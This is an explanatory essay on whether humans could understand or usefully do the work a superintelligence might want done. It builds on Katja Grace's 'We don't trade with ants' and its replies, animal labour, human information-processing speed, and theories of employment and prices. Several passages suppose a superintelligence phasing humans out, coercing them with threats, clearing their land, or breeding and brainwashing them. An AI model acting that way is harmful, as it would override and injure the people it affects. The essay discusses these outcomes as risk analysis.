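# Could humans understand, or usefully do, the tasks a superintelligence would want done?

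## The exchange about ants and what it is to understand a task

One question in the study of AI risk is whether an AI system far more capable than people would have any use for them. If people could do things such a system wanted done, it might gain more by paying them than by pushing them aside, and trade would then give humans some protection even from an AI that did not care about them. *We don't trade with ants* (2023), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, describes a common exchange about this idea, in which one person suggests that advanced AI might trade with us instead of killing us, and another answers, "We don't trade with ants."

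Grace thinks the reasoning that makes the reply sound decisive is mostly wrong about ants. According to that reasoning, humans are so much bigger, stronger and cleverer than ants that ants have nothing to offer, and if they did have something, humans would just take it. But ants could offer labour, which nobody can get out of a colony by force. The most a person can do is kill the ants and keep their dirt. Ants could do useful work such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue into cracks, watching for smoke inside walls and chasing other insects off crops (farmers have used them for pest control since about the year 400, by her account). They could also leave the kitchen when asked, so people wouldn't need to poison them. She estimates that a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for less than a human sweeper costs.

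She thinks humans don't trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. Humans cannot tell ants what they would like done, or get them to see that payment would follow. AI systems can talk to people, so they would not face this obstacle. Advanced AI is unlikely to fit the comparison because, as she points out, humans would have to be better than AI at many tasks, and AI systems would have to be willing to pay well for the work yet unable to say so, or even to warn people to get out of the way.

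Even so, Grace is not especially optimistic about how useful humans will be. Ants can do many things that humans can't, and she accepts that humans may at some point have no such advantage over AI. She claims only that the ant comparison, which people treat as decisive, depends on a barrier that won't exist between humans and AI.

But she also allows that the barrier with ants may be more than a missing language. Ants may lack the concepts needed to bargain, or the memory and lasting identity needed to keep a commitment made five minutes ago. A perfect translator would not fix these problems. They also make it less obvious that sharing a language with an AI would be enough for humans to be useful to it, since a human might hear and repeat every word the AI says and still lack the ideas needed to use them. This raises the question of how much a worker must understand to be worth employing.

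### Superintelligence, trade and training

The word "superintelligence" has a fairly settled meaning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a 1990s paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. Explaining things is part of dealing with others, so a superintelligence would by definition be better at giving instructions than any human teacher or foreman. If a human still failed to understand what it wanted, bad teaching would be an unlikely cause.

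Trade is an exchange that both sides agree to. Two features of trade bear on the ants. The first is that it creates value. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026), gives a small example in which a buyer and a seller each start with something worth 1 to them. If the goods are worth 6 to the buyer, who pays 3 for them, each ends up with 3, and the total has gone from 2 to 6 although nobody has made anything new.

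The other feature is that trade depends on promises. In the same example, a buyer who takes the goods and keeps the money ends with 5, and the seller ends with nothing. The reverse happens if the seller takes the money and keeps the goods. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, and since both can see this, they don't trade and stay at 1 each. An enforceable contract leaves a cheat with only 2, which is less than the 3 that honest dealing brings. This is why Grace's remark about memory and identity matters. Suppose a householder could tell the ants that a plate of honey will appear in the garden if they all leave the house. If no ant remembers the deal or considers itself bound by it, the ants may eat the honey and return to the kitchen within days, and the householder will have given up the honey for no lasting benefit.

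Training, unlike trade, shapes behaviour by reward or punishment and needs no agreement or grasp of terms. A dog that sits for a biscuit has not accepted an offer in any sense that would let it object to the terms. People disagree about where the line between training and trade falls. In a comment on Grace's essay, a reader named Robin argued that humans already trade with bees, giving labour and syrup for honey, and that an exploitative exchange is still a trade. Another reader proposed the microbes in the human gut, which get fed and help with digestion. Both sides gain with the microbes, and arguably with the bees, but neither bees nor microbes agree to anything, so neither case is trade under the definition above. Robin's other example, the monkeys in Bali that steal tourists' belongings and return them for snacks, comes much closer.

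The distinction matters because a creature can be useful without being anyone's trading partner, as sheepdogs are. Another reader in the same discussion brought up slaves, who were useful to their owners and understood them perfectly well, but lacked the power to refuse. Understanding can make trade possible without bringing it about, so whether humans could do the work is a separate question from whether anyone would offer them terms. Most of what follows concerns whether they could do the work.

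### Four levels of understanding

"Understanding a task" covers several abilities that are easy to mistake for one because people usually have them together. Separating four of them is useful, though the division was made for this question and is not a standard scheme from psychology or economics.

1. Understanding the instruction is knowing what to do next.
2. Understanding the test of success is being able to tell whether the work is good enough.
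3. Understanding the purpose is knowing what the result is for.
4. Understanding the reasons is grasping the ideas that explain why the purpose matters and why this task serves it.

For Grace's cafeteria floor, the instruction is to sweep after lunch and tip the sweepings into the bin behind the kitchen. The test of success is that no food remains, even under the counters, where nobody looks. The purpose is to keep mice out. The reasons are that mice go where there is food, that they carry disease into kitchens, and that a few crumbs under a counter are enough to feed one.

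An ant colony let loose on this floor would do some of the cleaning without understanding any of the task. Ants carry off crumbs because crumbs are food, so they are useful only where their foraging overlaps with what the owner wants. They would leave the dust and the paper napkins, and they would empty the sugar bowls as readily as they cleared the floor. The owner can steer them a little with bait or a barrier, but can't ask them to do anything.

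A dog is a step up from an ant. A patient trainer could teach one to pick wrappers and crusts off the floor and drop them in a bin on command. The dog then knows what to do next, which is the instruction or a good part of it, but it has no idea what a clean floor is. It can tell whether a treat has arrived, and if treats follow the sound of something landing in the bin, a clever dog may learn to fish out a crust and drop it in again. The trainer therefore has to stay, decide when the floor is clean and pick up whatever the dog has missed. The expense of this supervision, more than the dog's physical limits, makes it uneconomical as a cleaner. Supervision cost is the cost of instructing a worker, checking the work and repairing the mistakes.

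Suppose someone hands a new cleaner a broom, shows them the bin and tells them to sweep the floor, without mentioning that the purpose is to keep mice away. The cleaner understands the instruction and most of the test of success, because people know roughly what a swept floor looks like. For most of the floor, not knowing the purpose makes no difference. It matters when the instruction doesn't cover something, such as a sack of rice that has split in the storeroom. A cleaner who knows about the mice will deal with the rice, but one who doesn't may reasonably leave it, having done everything they were told. The same goes for the strip under the counters, where an outsider's idea of a clean floor may differ from the manager's. Knowing the purpose often fills a gap in the test of success. A longer list of instructions can fill it too, but takes more work.

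The manager has all four, and knowing the reasons, not just the purpose, makes it possible to change the task. If there are droppings on the shelves although the floor is spotless, a manager who knows how mice live will stop worrying about crumbs and look for the hole in the wall. But the manager probably understands the reasons only in part. Few people who run cafeterias could explain how a mouse passes an infection to a sandwich. They take the health inspector's word for it, and the inspector may have taken it from a course. People understand reasons to different degrees, and quite possibly nobody in the building knows all of them.

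The levels do not form a strict order, either. A diner may know why a cafeteria should be free of mice without knowing how to work the floor-scrubbing machine. All four levels concern the task, but a bargain also has terms, which can be understood separately. The new cleaner understood the wage before learning anything about the floor, whereas the dog understands some of the task but none of the terms.

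Of the shortcomings Grace concedes in ants, missing memory and missing identity are obstacles to keeping a bargain. Humans have enough of both to hold a job for thirty years or pay off a mortgage, so they don't share this problem, although some people will always break their word. Missing concepts could be a problem for humans too. A superintelligence might well have aims that rest on ideas no human has ever had, in which case humans could not understand the reasons for a task, and possibly not its purpose either. It is unclear how much else they would fail to understand. The cleaner loses very little by not knowing about the mice. A human working for a superintelligence might be in the same position, or the tasks might be such that, without the reasons, nobody could tell a good result from a bad one, or even follow the next step.

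### Three views

People who think about this divide, roughly, into three camps.

Some hold that humans would understand too little to be useful. Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, raised a version of this worry in the episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). An AI might want someone to sweep around its server racks, but the racks could be so finely tuned, with parts no one may touch and parts only one kind of broom may touch, that explaining the job would be more trouble than doing it. Defenders of this view would have to show that the problem is general, either because the tasks a superintelligence wanted done could not be divided into pieces with an instruction and a test of success that a human can manage, or because supervising those pieces would be more trouble than they were worth. It would not be enough to show that a superintelligence would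 have thoughts humans can't follow.

Others hold that useful work needs little understanding. Grace leans this way, since she doubts that productive trade requires anything like the smarter party's full set of concepts. On this view, the worker needs the instruction and at most the test of success, and the employer can keep the purpose and the reasons to itself. Defenders of this view would have to show that a superintelligence would want work of this kind, and that the work goes well enough when only the employer knows what it is for. Problems like the split sacks of rice make the second claim harder to show. If the worker can't notice them, the employer must, either by watching closely or by anticipating everything that could go wrong.

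The remaining view is that a superintelligence would choose machines whatever humans understood. Rob Bensinger, replying to Grace's essay, wrote that an AI that kept people around only for their arms and brains would inevitably phase them out. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that exchange stops protecting humans once the AI no longer depends on them. Defenders of this view have to claim that, for any job a human could do, a superintelligence could build or adapt something that does it at lower cost, counting everything the human consumes. Salib and Goldstein argue instead that human labour could stay worth buying even after AI is better at every task.

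Someone who says "we don't trade with ants" may mean that humans would be too dim to employ or that they would be too expensive. These objections can sound alike, but different evidence bears on each. If a superintelligence could explain any job to anyone in a minute, humans would no longer be too dim to employ, but the objection about expense would be unaffected.

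## The case that humans would understand too little to be useful

Several readers of Grace's essay thought she had blamed too much on the language barrier. If someone removed it tomorrow, they argued, ants would still make hopeless employees, and the reasons might apply to humans working for a superintelligence. No single reader set out the whole argument, but their replies fit together into one with four steps:

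1. Most work worth paying for takes planning, judgement and flexibility, as well as a suitable body.
2. Ants have almost none of these abilities, so they would be of little use even if they could talk.
3. A superintelligence could be as far ahead of humans in these abilities as humans are ahead of ants.
4. Instructing and checking a worker that far behind would cost more than the work was worth.

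The first two steps look right for most of the jobs on Grace's list. A reader who posts as Hoagy pointed out that ants are physically able to do these jobs but lack the minds for them, and can't coordinate among themselves to do them unless a job almost exactly matches what they evolved to do. Hoagy concluded that the failure to communicate is really a failure to think and act with enough flexibility and abstraction. Grace's argument works only if the obstacle is one that humans don't share with ants. Humans can certainly talk to an AI, but it is much less certain that they think flexibly enough to be useful to one.

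Another reader supposed that the ants had understood the offer and agreed to clean the cafeteria floor for five kilograms of sugar. The reader asked whether they could make a good plan, tell when the floor was clean enough, motivate their team, and work out where to put the debris if a human janitor had moved the bin since the day before.

The question about cleanliness concerns how to judge success. Planning and the moved bin both concern the instruction, which no employer can spell out completely. "Put it in the bin" works on a human cleaner because the cleaner knows what bins are for, knows that people move them, and will look around for one without noticing a problem. An employer of ants would have to list every place where the bin might be. Motivation is a different difficulty because it concerns the colony, which has no foreman to talk to, even for someone who could talk to every ant.

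Ants told to leave a house might soon return because they forget, or, as one reader suggested, because they cannot reason about the future. That reader thought humans might likewise lack concepts needed for meaningful trade with an advanced AI. A reader posting as nim ranked creatures by how well they predict what will happen. Chickens run towards an opening door because it often means scraps, a dog will leave the livestock alone and eat what its owner provides, and a person will sit through months of meetings for a salary and a pension. Creatures that can see further ahead can be motivated by more distant rewards. Humans rank high, but a system that planned over centuries might still find them frustrating, since few people will put up with much now for a payment in the year 2400.

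### Whether the gap would be of the same kind

This applies to humans only if the third step holds, and that step is much harder to establish than the first two. Suppose a superintelligence asks a technician to change a filter in a machine it designed. She knows what to do and does it neatly. But the machine has been humming at a slightly different pitch since the morning, a sign to its designer that the filter has to stay in for another day. The technician heard the hum but didn't think it mattered, and changing the filter ruins a month's output. From the AI's perspective, she has made the same kind of mistake as ants that drop crumbs where the bin used to be. If most jobs were like this one, Hoagy's point about ants would apply fully to humans.

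However, a worker can be far less intelligent than an employer and still do the job. A person can find a bin that has moved, which an ant can't, and having a cleverer employer doesn't change that. People would be no worse at carrying boxes or reading a dial after a superintelligence arrived. So the size of the gap can't settle the question on its own. Defenders of the third step also have to claim that a superintelligence would mostly want work that goes wrong in ways humans can't see.

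Humans might understand too little to be useful in a place that a superintelligence had built for its own purposes, since it might contain very few ordinary boxes and dials. A medieval ploughman in a chip factory would find almost nothing he could help with, however strong and sensible he was. But a few years of teaching could make him a passable technician, which no amount of teaching would do for an ant. Some philosophers argue that some concepts are permanently out of human reach, and whether humans could learn enough to help a superintelligence depends partly on whether that is true.

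Ordinary working life offers some support for the fourth step, because delegating takes effort even when the worker is able. One reader thought that a cleaner with an IQ of 80 might be worth hiring for routine jobs, but not for clearing up after a large event with no instructions except to report when it was done. The same reader was not supervising ten master's students, and didn't think it would help if all ten were smarter than their supervisor. If supervising brilliant students can take more effort than their work is worth, the same could be true of humans working for a superintelligence, even if the gap in ability is much smaller than the one between humans and ants.

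This comparison is weaker than it looks, though. A professor has limited time and attention, but a superintelligence running as software could probably copy itself and give every worker a private supervisor with endless patience and a perfect memory of that worker's usual mistakes. Supervision would still take resources, but the shortage of attention that makes a professor turn students away might not exist.

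### How fast a person can take instructions

Even if people understood the tasks, they might be too slow to help. One reader thought the difference in speed between people and AI systems would almost certainly be a barrier to communication. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, whatever the person is doing. A bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. In the game of Twenty Questions, a player takes a few seconds to think of a thing, and twenty such answers can pick it out from about a million possibilities. That is 20 bits in a few seconds, or 10 bits per second or less.

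Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, this estimate counts only what changes the outcome of the task, so it leaves out much of what the typist's body is doing, such as how hard they press each key. It is also an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a strict ceiling. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

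Suppose a superintelligence had one megabyte of instructions for a human worker. A megabyte is 8 million bits, so at 10 bits per second the worker would need 800,000 seconds to absorb it, or a little over nine days without sleep. Two machines on a home connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer the same file in less than a tenth of a second.

But nine days is an overestimate, because it assumes that every bit is new information to the worker. A megabyte of English prose is a million characters, or roughly 200,000 words, and carries only about a million bits of information. The times below use Zheng and Meister's rates for listening and reading.

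| One megabyte of | Information | Rate | Time without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data with no redundancy | 8 million bits | 10 bits per second | about 9 days |
| English prose, heard | 1 million bits | 13 bits per second | about 21 hours |
| English prose, read | 1 million bits | 28 to 45 bits per second | 6 to 10 hours |

A day or two of reading is not much of an obstacle to employing someone, since many new employees spend longer than that learning where things are. Remembering 200,000 words is harder, but a worker can keep the manual and look things up.

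Instructions can also leave out whatever the worker already knows how to do. "Take this crate up to the third floor" carries about 40 bits, and the person already knows how to keep their balance, open doors and climb stairs. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that including unconscious processes like walking could give much higher rates. For physical work, much of the worker's value may lie in those processes, which nobody has to put into words.

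A slow worker can still be useful. People plant orchards and get on with other things during the years before the fruit comes, and a superintelligence could do the same while a human carried a crate upstairs. Slowness matters more in jobs that need a lot of conversation. If a worker checking a machine with an odd hum has to stop and ask a question, the superintelligence waits for the question, the worker absorbs the answer at human speed, and the machine keeps running in the meantime. A better connection between them might not help much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking remark that typing through a very advanced Neuralink, a brain implant, may eventually approach the rate of a phone call.

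This is a better argument for the pessimists than the nine days. An employer can avoid conversation by describing the job once and leaving the worker to it, but only if the worker can be trusted to fill in what the description omits. The less the worker understands, the more often the employer has to step in, and each intervention happens at human pace. Poor understanding therefore makes human slowness a bigger problem.

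### Ants and dogs that already work

A reader posting as dust_to_must objected to the first step of the argument, that useful work takes planning and judgement. The reader argued that people know a lot about training dogs, so they could probably teach a creature with a dog's intelligence and an ant colony's bodies to do many of the jobs on Grace's list. Most of those jobs, the reader guessed, only require a set response to a signal. Training links the signal to whatever the employer cares about, and the worker needn't know what that is. The reader agreed that a smarter partner is more valuable, but argued that some thresholds matter more than others and that humans have passed several that ants have not, including a dog's level of understanding, some self-awareness and a passable idea of how parts of the world work.

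Real ants suggest that even a dog's level of understanding is sometimes more than a job requires. The first written record of biological pest control is about weaver ants and dates from the year 304 (Van Mele 2008, *A historical review of research on the weaver ant Oecophylla*), about a century before the date Grace gives. Weaver ants live in trees, patrol the canopy, and eat or drive off many of the insects that damage fruit. Farmers in China and Vietnam moved nests into their citrus trees and linked neighbouring trees with canes or rope so that the ants could spread, according to PestNet's *Green weaver ant*. Van Mele reports that Vietnamese citrus farmers who looked after weaver ants spent on average half as much on agrochemicals as farmers without them and got similar yields. Up to a fifth of the orange growers used no pesticide. Farmers who keep ants may differ from their neighbours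 in other ways, so the ants may not explain the whole difference, but seventeen centuries of use is fairly good evidence that they help.

The weaver ants understand nothing about the task. They defend their territory, which the farmer has arranged to be an orchard. This is the exception Hoagy allowed for, a job that matches what the animal does anyway. Piqueret, Bourachot and colleagues (2022) report a more surprising case in *Ants detect cancer cells through volatile organic compounds*. They trained ants to detect cancer cells by smell, which no ant evolved to do.

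Cancer cells give off a different mixture of airborne chemicals from healthy cells, and ants have a very good sense of smell. Researchers put 36 ants of the species *Formica fusca*, one at a time, into a small circular arena where a drop of sugar solution sat above a tube of human ovarian cancer cells. Over three training trials each, the ants got faster at finding the sugar. The researchers then took the sugar away and tested each ant twice, with the smell of the cancer cells in one place and the smell of the liquid they grew in in another. The ants spent significantly more time near the cancer cells.

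That showed only that ants could tell whether cells were present, so the team repeated the procedure with breast cells. Of 47 ants, 25 learned the smell of a cancerous line and 22 the smell of a healthy one, and both groups later preferred the smell they had learned. Another 49 ants told two kinds of breast cancer apart. A chemical analysis confirmed that each type of cell had its own pattern of airborne compounds. Training an ant took about 30 minutes, compared with 6 to 12 months for a dog. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, two dogs trained for five months and 1,531 trials before identifying 90.3% of samples correctly.

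Cells in a dish are a much easier target than a patient. In *Ants act as olfactory bio-detectors of tumours in patient-derived xenograft mice*, Piqueret, Montaudon and colleagues (2023) went further by training ants on urine from mice that carried human tumours. The 35 ants spent about 20% more time near the urine of mice with tumours than near healthy urine, according to Live Science's *Ants can detect the scent of cancer in urine*. That preference is too mild for a single ant to provide a reliable diagnosis, so people make the ants useful by timing many of them and averaging the results.

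Dogs have got further with the same division of labour. France's Institut National du Cancer (2026) summarises a test of breath samples from 1,502 people, in which a statistical model combined the dogs' responses and caught 90.8% of cancers, while correctly clearing 91.3% of the people without cancer. Institut Curie's *From canine odorology to electronic noses* (2025) reports that dogs in the KDOG1 trial could detect breast cancer from women's sweat, but not accurately enough for clinical use.

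These animals are a problem for the first step of the argument. Detecting cancer takes planning and judgement, but the ant or the dog has to supply almost none of it. The researchers choose the samples, decide what counts as an answer, know what a tumour is and deal with the moved bin. Even if humans were to a superintelligence what ants are to a cancer laboratory, they could still be useful to it, provided it wanted something they could supply and was willing to do the rest of the thinking.

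Still, the pessimists can fairly reply that people have found very few jobs for ants in seventeen centuries, and that each one requires people either to find work that suits an existing instinct or to watch and time the ant closely. The list may be short partly because people have not looked very hard. Van Mele counts fewer than 70 scientific publications since the early 1970s on weaver ants as pest control in Asia, and fewer than 25 in Africa, and finds that politics and markets influenced how far research programmes took them up. A superintelligence looking for jobs that humans could do would presumably search more thoroughly, if it thought the search worthwhile.

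### Useful animals and their owners

Animals can be useful to humans without getting a share of the proceeds. In the most popular reply to Grace's essay, the writer Gwern observed that humans communicate with many animals and put them to productive use, and that some of these animals even understand payment and exchange. Humans still don't trade with them. The dog that plays Lassie gets a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears no matter how many millions she earns for her trainer, and if she won't behave, people breed a dog that will.

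This is a serious difficulty for Grace, because if communication were the main obstacle, animals that people can communicate with should get better terms. One reader defended her by saying they would happily give a dog many treats to stop eating deer droppings, which lead to expensive vet visits, but can't explain the offer. Better communication would make that deal possible. Gwern agreed that such deals happen, and had made some with a cat, but compared them to the few market transactions in a Stalinist economy, because the pet's owner still decides nearly everything.

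The force of Gwern's examples against Grace's explanation depends on what the animals understand. A reader posting as George3d6 denied that animals grasp reward and instruction at all, and said this was why people breed them instead of trading with them. Gwern cited vampire bats, which share food with one another over long periods and keep track of which bats fail to return the favour. George3d6 answered that bats may understand other bats without understanding humans. If George3d6 is right, Grace's explanation survives, because a lack of mutual understanding is still what prevents trade. But the case of slaves shows that people might not have traded with the animals even if the animals had understood them completely.

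Owning a worker, unlike trading with one, lets the owner keep nearly all the gains and alter the worker. People made dogs out of wolves by choosing which ones to breed. The Syrian wild ass was less cooperative, and Gwern notes that humans drove it to extinction after they found that horses were better to ride. dust_to_must worried that an AI might similarly keep humans for a few features it valued and breed or brainwash away the rest. This could happen even if humans were useful, since people took so much trouble to change dogs because dogs were useful.

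Understanding can make a worker easier to coerce. Filan, commenting on Grace's essay, pointed out that if ants could understand and believe a threat to poison them, they would give in and the householder would never need to buy the poison. Another reader, JakubK, replied that ants clever enough to understand the threat might also be clever enough to bargain. If killing them would cost twenty dollars, they could offer to leave for one. Their bargaining power would come entirely from that cost, so it would shrink if poison got cheaper.

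## The case that useful work needs little understanding

Grace argues that trade creates value whenever one party can do something the other needs. She has in mind bargains like ants offering to leave a house for a dollar. The ants would need to know where to go and what they would get for going, but not why anyone wants a kitchen without ants.

Two parties can trade without sharing many ideas. Suppose a physicist pays a farmer to let her bury a particle detector in his field. He has to understand where the hole will be, how long the detector will stay there and what the rent is. His ignorance of particle physics harms neither of them. Grace doubts that trade needs the smarter party's full set of concepts, and she gives an even simpler example. Telling ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would achieve a lot, she says, and involves no difficult ideas.

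This is a good reply to the claim that a gap in concepts rules out all trade, but it leaves open how many of a superintelligence's wants would be as easy to put into words. The farmer can trade with the physicist because she needs a hole dug, but he would be no use if she needed help with the readings.

### What a million ants would cost

Grace uses a rough calculation about the cafeteria floor to support her claim that ants would be worth paying. Some of its figures come from websites, and others are her guesses.

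| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Food for one ant | 2 mg a day | A website she calls random |
| Food for a million ants | 2 kg a day | Multiplication |
| Cost of that much sugar | About $3 | Rough price |
| Daily wage for the colony | $5 | Guess, raised from $3 so that working beats foraging |
| What a colony can carry | 70 g a day | Guess, from meat ants stripping a 1.5 kg carcass in three weeks |
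| Crumbs on the floor | Under 50 g a day | Guess, from one torn-up bread roll |
| A human cleaner | About $35 an hour | A website's US average |

The colony can carry away more than lands on the floor, so Grace prices a clean floor at about $5 a day. That is only slightly cheaper than a human cleaner. At $35 an hour, $5 buys between eight and nine minutes of a cleaner's time, and a brisk person might sweep a small cafeteria in not much longer. If the ants charged $10, the human could easily be cheaper.

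The colony in the estimate also looks far too big for the job, since a million ants eat forty times the weight of the crumbs they would clear. Grace takes its food consumption from a colony of a million and its carrying speed from a colony of meat ants whose size she doesn't give. A smaller colony might do the same work for less. But the estimate leaves out the cost of supervision, which the pessimists expect to be the largest item.

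None of this weakens her argument much, because she chose the floor as a job where ants have little advantage. The outside of a skyscraper is far harder than a floor for a person to clean, but she expects the two to be about equally hard for an ant. The calculation makes it plausible that some price would suit both sides, at least for jobs like cleaning a skyscraper.

### Getting out of the way

The least demanding service Grace mentions is ants leaving a house. This takes almost no skill, the result is easy to check, and the ants need to understand only the terms of the deal. Even a creature with no useful abilities can trade its departure for something. Another commenter on the ant comparison imagined the same sort of bargain with mosquitoes, which would get large supplies of stored blood in return for never biting anyone again. The mosquitoes would eat better, and people would be free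 of several tropical diseases.

The mosquitoes would get something they want. "Go over there and we won't kill you" is closer to extortion, because the householder offers the ants nothing except not harming them. People often refuse such terms out of pride, but there is also a strategic reason to refuse, since anyone known for giving in to threats gives others a reason to make them. English kings paid Viking raiders to go away, a tribute later known as danegeld, and the raiders came back for more. It may therefore be best never to give in, even when giving in once would do less harm than fighting.

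Whether this reasoning applies depends on why the other party would do the harm. A blackmailer makes a threat only to get something for it, so a victim who is certain to refuse can deter him. A householder who poisons ants wants a clean kitchen and would use the poison whether or not the ants could bargain. Similarly, if a superintelligence wanted a valley for some project and meant to clear it in any case, the people living there would gain nothing by refusing to leave.

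Some people would refuse anyway, or accept and then break the bargain. One reader of Grace's essay guessed that between 0.1% and 20% of people, depending on the population, would take "leave or die" as an insult and try to hurt whoever made the offer. They would respect an AI's claim to the land no more than ants respect a householder's claim to the kitchen. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, and the reader would not make such a deal even with talking ants if 1% of them were likely to respond by chewing through the wiring or spreading through the bed.

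The usual reply is that humans, unlike ants, can make agreements and keep them. They can also make one another keep them. Governments have moved villages to make room for reservoirs, and typically most residents left, the police carried out a few who refused, and the reservoir filled on schedule. An AI that dealt with a government would need only enough honest officials to hold everyone else to the bargain. Some of the 80 million would also resist if nobody made them an offer, so not all of their sabotage should be attributed to bargaining.

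But this reply has limits. Poisoning the whole colony would end a householder's worries about sabotage, while bargaining would not, because it leaves the saboteurs alive in the garden. People can also sell their departure only if they have somewhere else to go. A superintelligence that wanted one valley might pay them to leave it, but that trade would be impossible if it wanted all the land.

### Working to orders

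Leaving is a single act, but most jobs consist of many acts that nobody can list in advance. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), the economist Herbert Simon explained why people agree to do such jobs. The parties to a sales contract settle what the buyer will get and what it will cost, whereas a worker under an employment contract takes a wage and lets the employer decide later what the work will be, within a range the worker is willing to accept.

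In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon named two conditions that together favour employment. The employer is uncertain which actions will turn out to be useful, and the worker cares less than the employer about which of them to carry out. In his example, an employer hiring a secretary doesn't know which letters he will want typed, and she has no great preference for typing one over another.

Some invented numbers show why this helps both of them. Suppose the employer will need one of two letters tomorrow, each equally likely. The right letter is worth $10 to him and the wrong one nothing, and typing either is $2 worth of trouble for the secretary. If they settle on a letter today, the deal is worth $5 to him on average, which leaves $3 to share after her $2 of trouble. If she agrees instead to type whichever letter he names tomorrow, the deal is worth $10 to him, which leaves $8. Any wage between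 $2 and $10 then makes both of them better off, and she needn't know what either letter is for.

The same reasoning limits what an employer may order. If one of the letters is a libel that would bring her $30 worth of trouble, her average cost rises to $16, which is more than the letters are worth. Both then do better to leave the libel out of the agreement.

Simon's model therefore shows that a self-interested worker can rationally agree to obey orders without knowing what they will be or judging whether they are wise. It assumes that she can carry out the orders and can tell which ones would hurt her. The second assumption may be harder to meet when the employer is a superintelligence. The secretary can read the libel, but someone mixing powders for a purpose beyond human understanding might have no idea which mixture would poison the street, and so could not say which orders to rule out.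 Agreeing sensibly to a range of orders can take more understanding than following any one of them.

Later economists relaxed Simon's assumption that the worker hardly minds which task comes up. *Submitting to Authority* (Wernerfelt, 2025) starts from an advertisement for a secretary at MIT whose duties include helping with conferences, which might mean booking a hotel room or travelling. In the paper's model, only the worker ever observes how burdensome a task is to do, and only the boss ever observes how valuable it is to her. The worker can object that a task is too burdensome, and the boss can then withdraw the order or insist that the task is important. In each block of tasks, the worker has a fixed number of chances to object and the boss has a fixed number of chances to insist.

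For example, if one task in ten is unusually burdensome, the worker may object ten times in a block of 100 tasks. If half of all tasks are important, the boss may insist five times. Anyone who uses these up on trivial cases has none left for serious ones. Wernerfelt proves that as the blocks get longer and both sides become more patient, the total gain approaches the most any arrangement could produce.

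This result supports the view that work needs little understanding, because the boss can say that a task matters without explaining why. The limit on how often she can say so keeps her fairly honest. But both sides must know in advance how often burdensome and valuable tasks come up. Human workers have a fair idea of this from other jobs. Nobody has worked for a superintelligence, so the first people to do so would be guessing.

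In Raith (2021), *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, the worker obeys to keep the job and needs no faith in the employer's judgement. The employer can punish only by dismissal, so the wage has to be high enough to make the job worth keeping. Raith finds that if many people could do each task and compete for it, the employer does better to buy tasks one at a time. Customers do this through Uber and TaskRabbit, and AI agents do it when they pay people to run errands.

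### Working to prices

Unlike an order, which specifies what to do but may leave out how much it matters, a price generally conveys how much something matters without specifying what to do about it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) used tin as his main example to examine how an economy can draw on facts scattered among millions of people, none of whom knows more than a few of them.

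Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. The few people who know about it start competing for the remaining supply, and the price goes up. Manufacturers who don't know what happened see the higher price and switch to another material where that is easy. Demand for that material then raises its price, so its users start looking for substitutes too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, and hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Hayek thought it very significant that they don't need to know whether demand rose or supply fell. He was struck by "how little the individual participants need to know" to do the right thing.

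A superintelligence could use prices in the same way. It might offer $400 a kilogram for a grey lichen that grows on north-facing walls, and within days people all over the country would be climbing ladders to collect it. They would only need to recognise the lichen and count the money. The buyer would not have to tell anyone which wall to try or how to persuade its owner to allow a ladder.

Hayek offers an explanation and an example rather than a formal proof. He shows that people can serve a purpose they know nothing about, provided they can learn from the price how much a good is worth to somebody. He also admits that the adjustments are probably never perfect. And the people in his example understand a good deal. The manufacturer doesn't know why tin is scarce but does know which products can do without it, which he couldn't learn from any price. Hayek puts great weight on such knowledge.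 He thinks practically everyone has some advantage over everyone else because of what they know about their own circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship with space in its hold.

If that were also true of a superintelligence, it would be a separate argument for human usefulness, because people would have local knowledge that their employer lacked. But Hayek was arguing against central planners, who had to rely on statistics that left out local detail. A superintelligence with enough cameras and sensors might spot the idle machine without human help.

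### Working to rules

In *On Computable Numbers*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1936) reduced a worker's need for understanding further than either economist had. At the time, a computer was a person who did calculations. Turing wanted to know what such a person could possibly work out by following fixed rules, so he broke the job into steps too simple to divide further.

His computer is a person who works on a strip of paper divided into squares. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once and has only a limited number of "states of mind", each of which amounts to remembering which stage comes next. In a single step, the person changes at most one symbol or shifts attention to nearby squares, and may also change state of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind completely determine what the person does.

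A person can, for example, add one to a number written in binary without knowing that the marks are numbers. They start at the right-hand digit and need only two rules. If the digit is 1, they change it to 0, move one place to the left and look again. If the digit is 0 or the place is blank, they write 1 there and stop. Following these rules turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

Turing then removed the state of mind as well. He imagined a person who does one step, goes away, forgets the work and comes back later. The person can still continue if they left a note with enough instructions to carry out one step and write the next note. A different person could presumably follow each note, so thousands of people could carry out a long calculation without any of them knowing what it was for.

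Turing concluded from this analysis that a machine could do whatever a person could do by following such rules. He acknowledged that this part of the paper had to rest on intuition, since no theorem can establish that he had captured everything people mean by calculating. Conversely, a patient person with enough paper could carry out any program that a computer can run. If a superintelligence were a computer program, people could in principle work through its thoughts with pencil and paper without understanding any of them.

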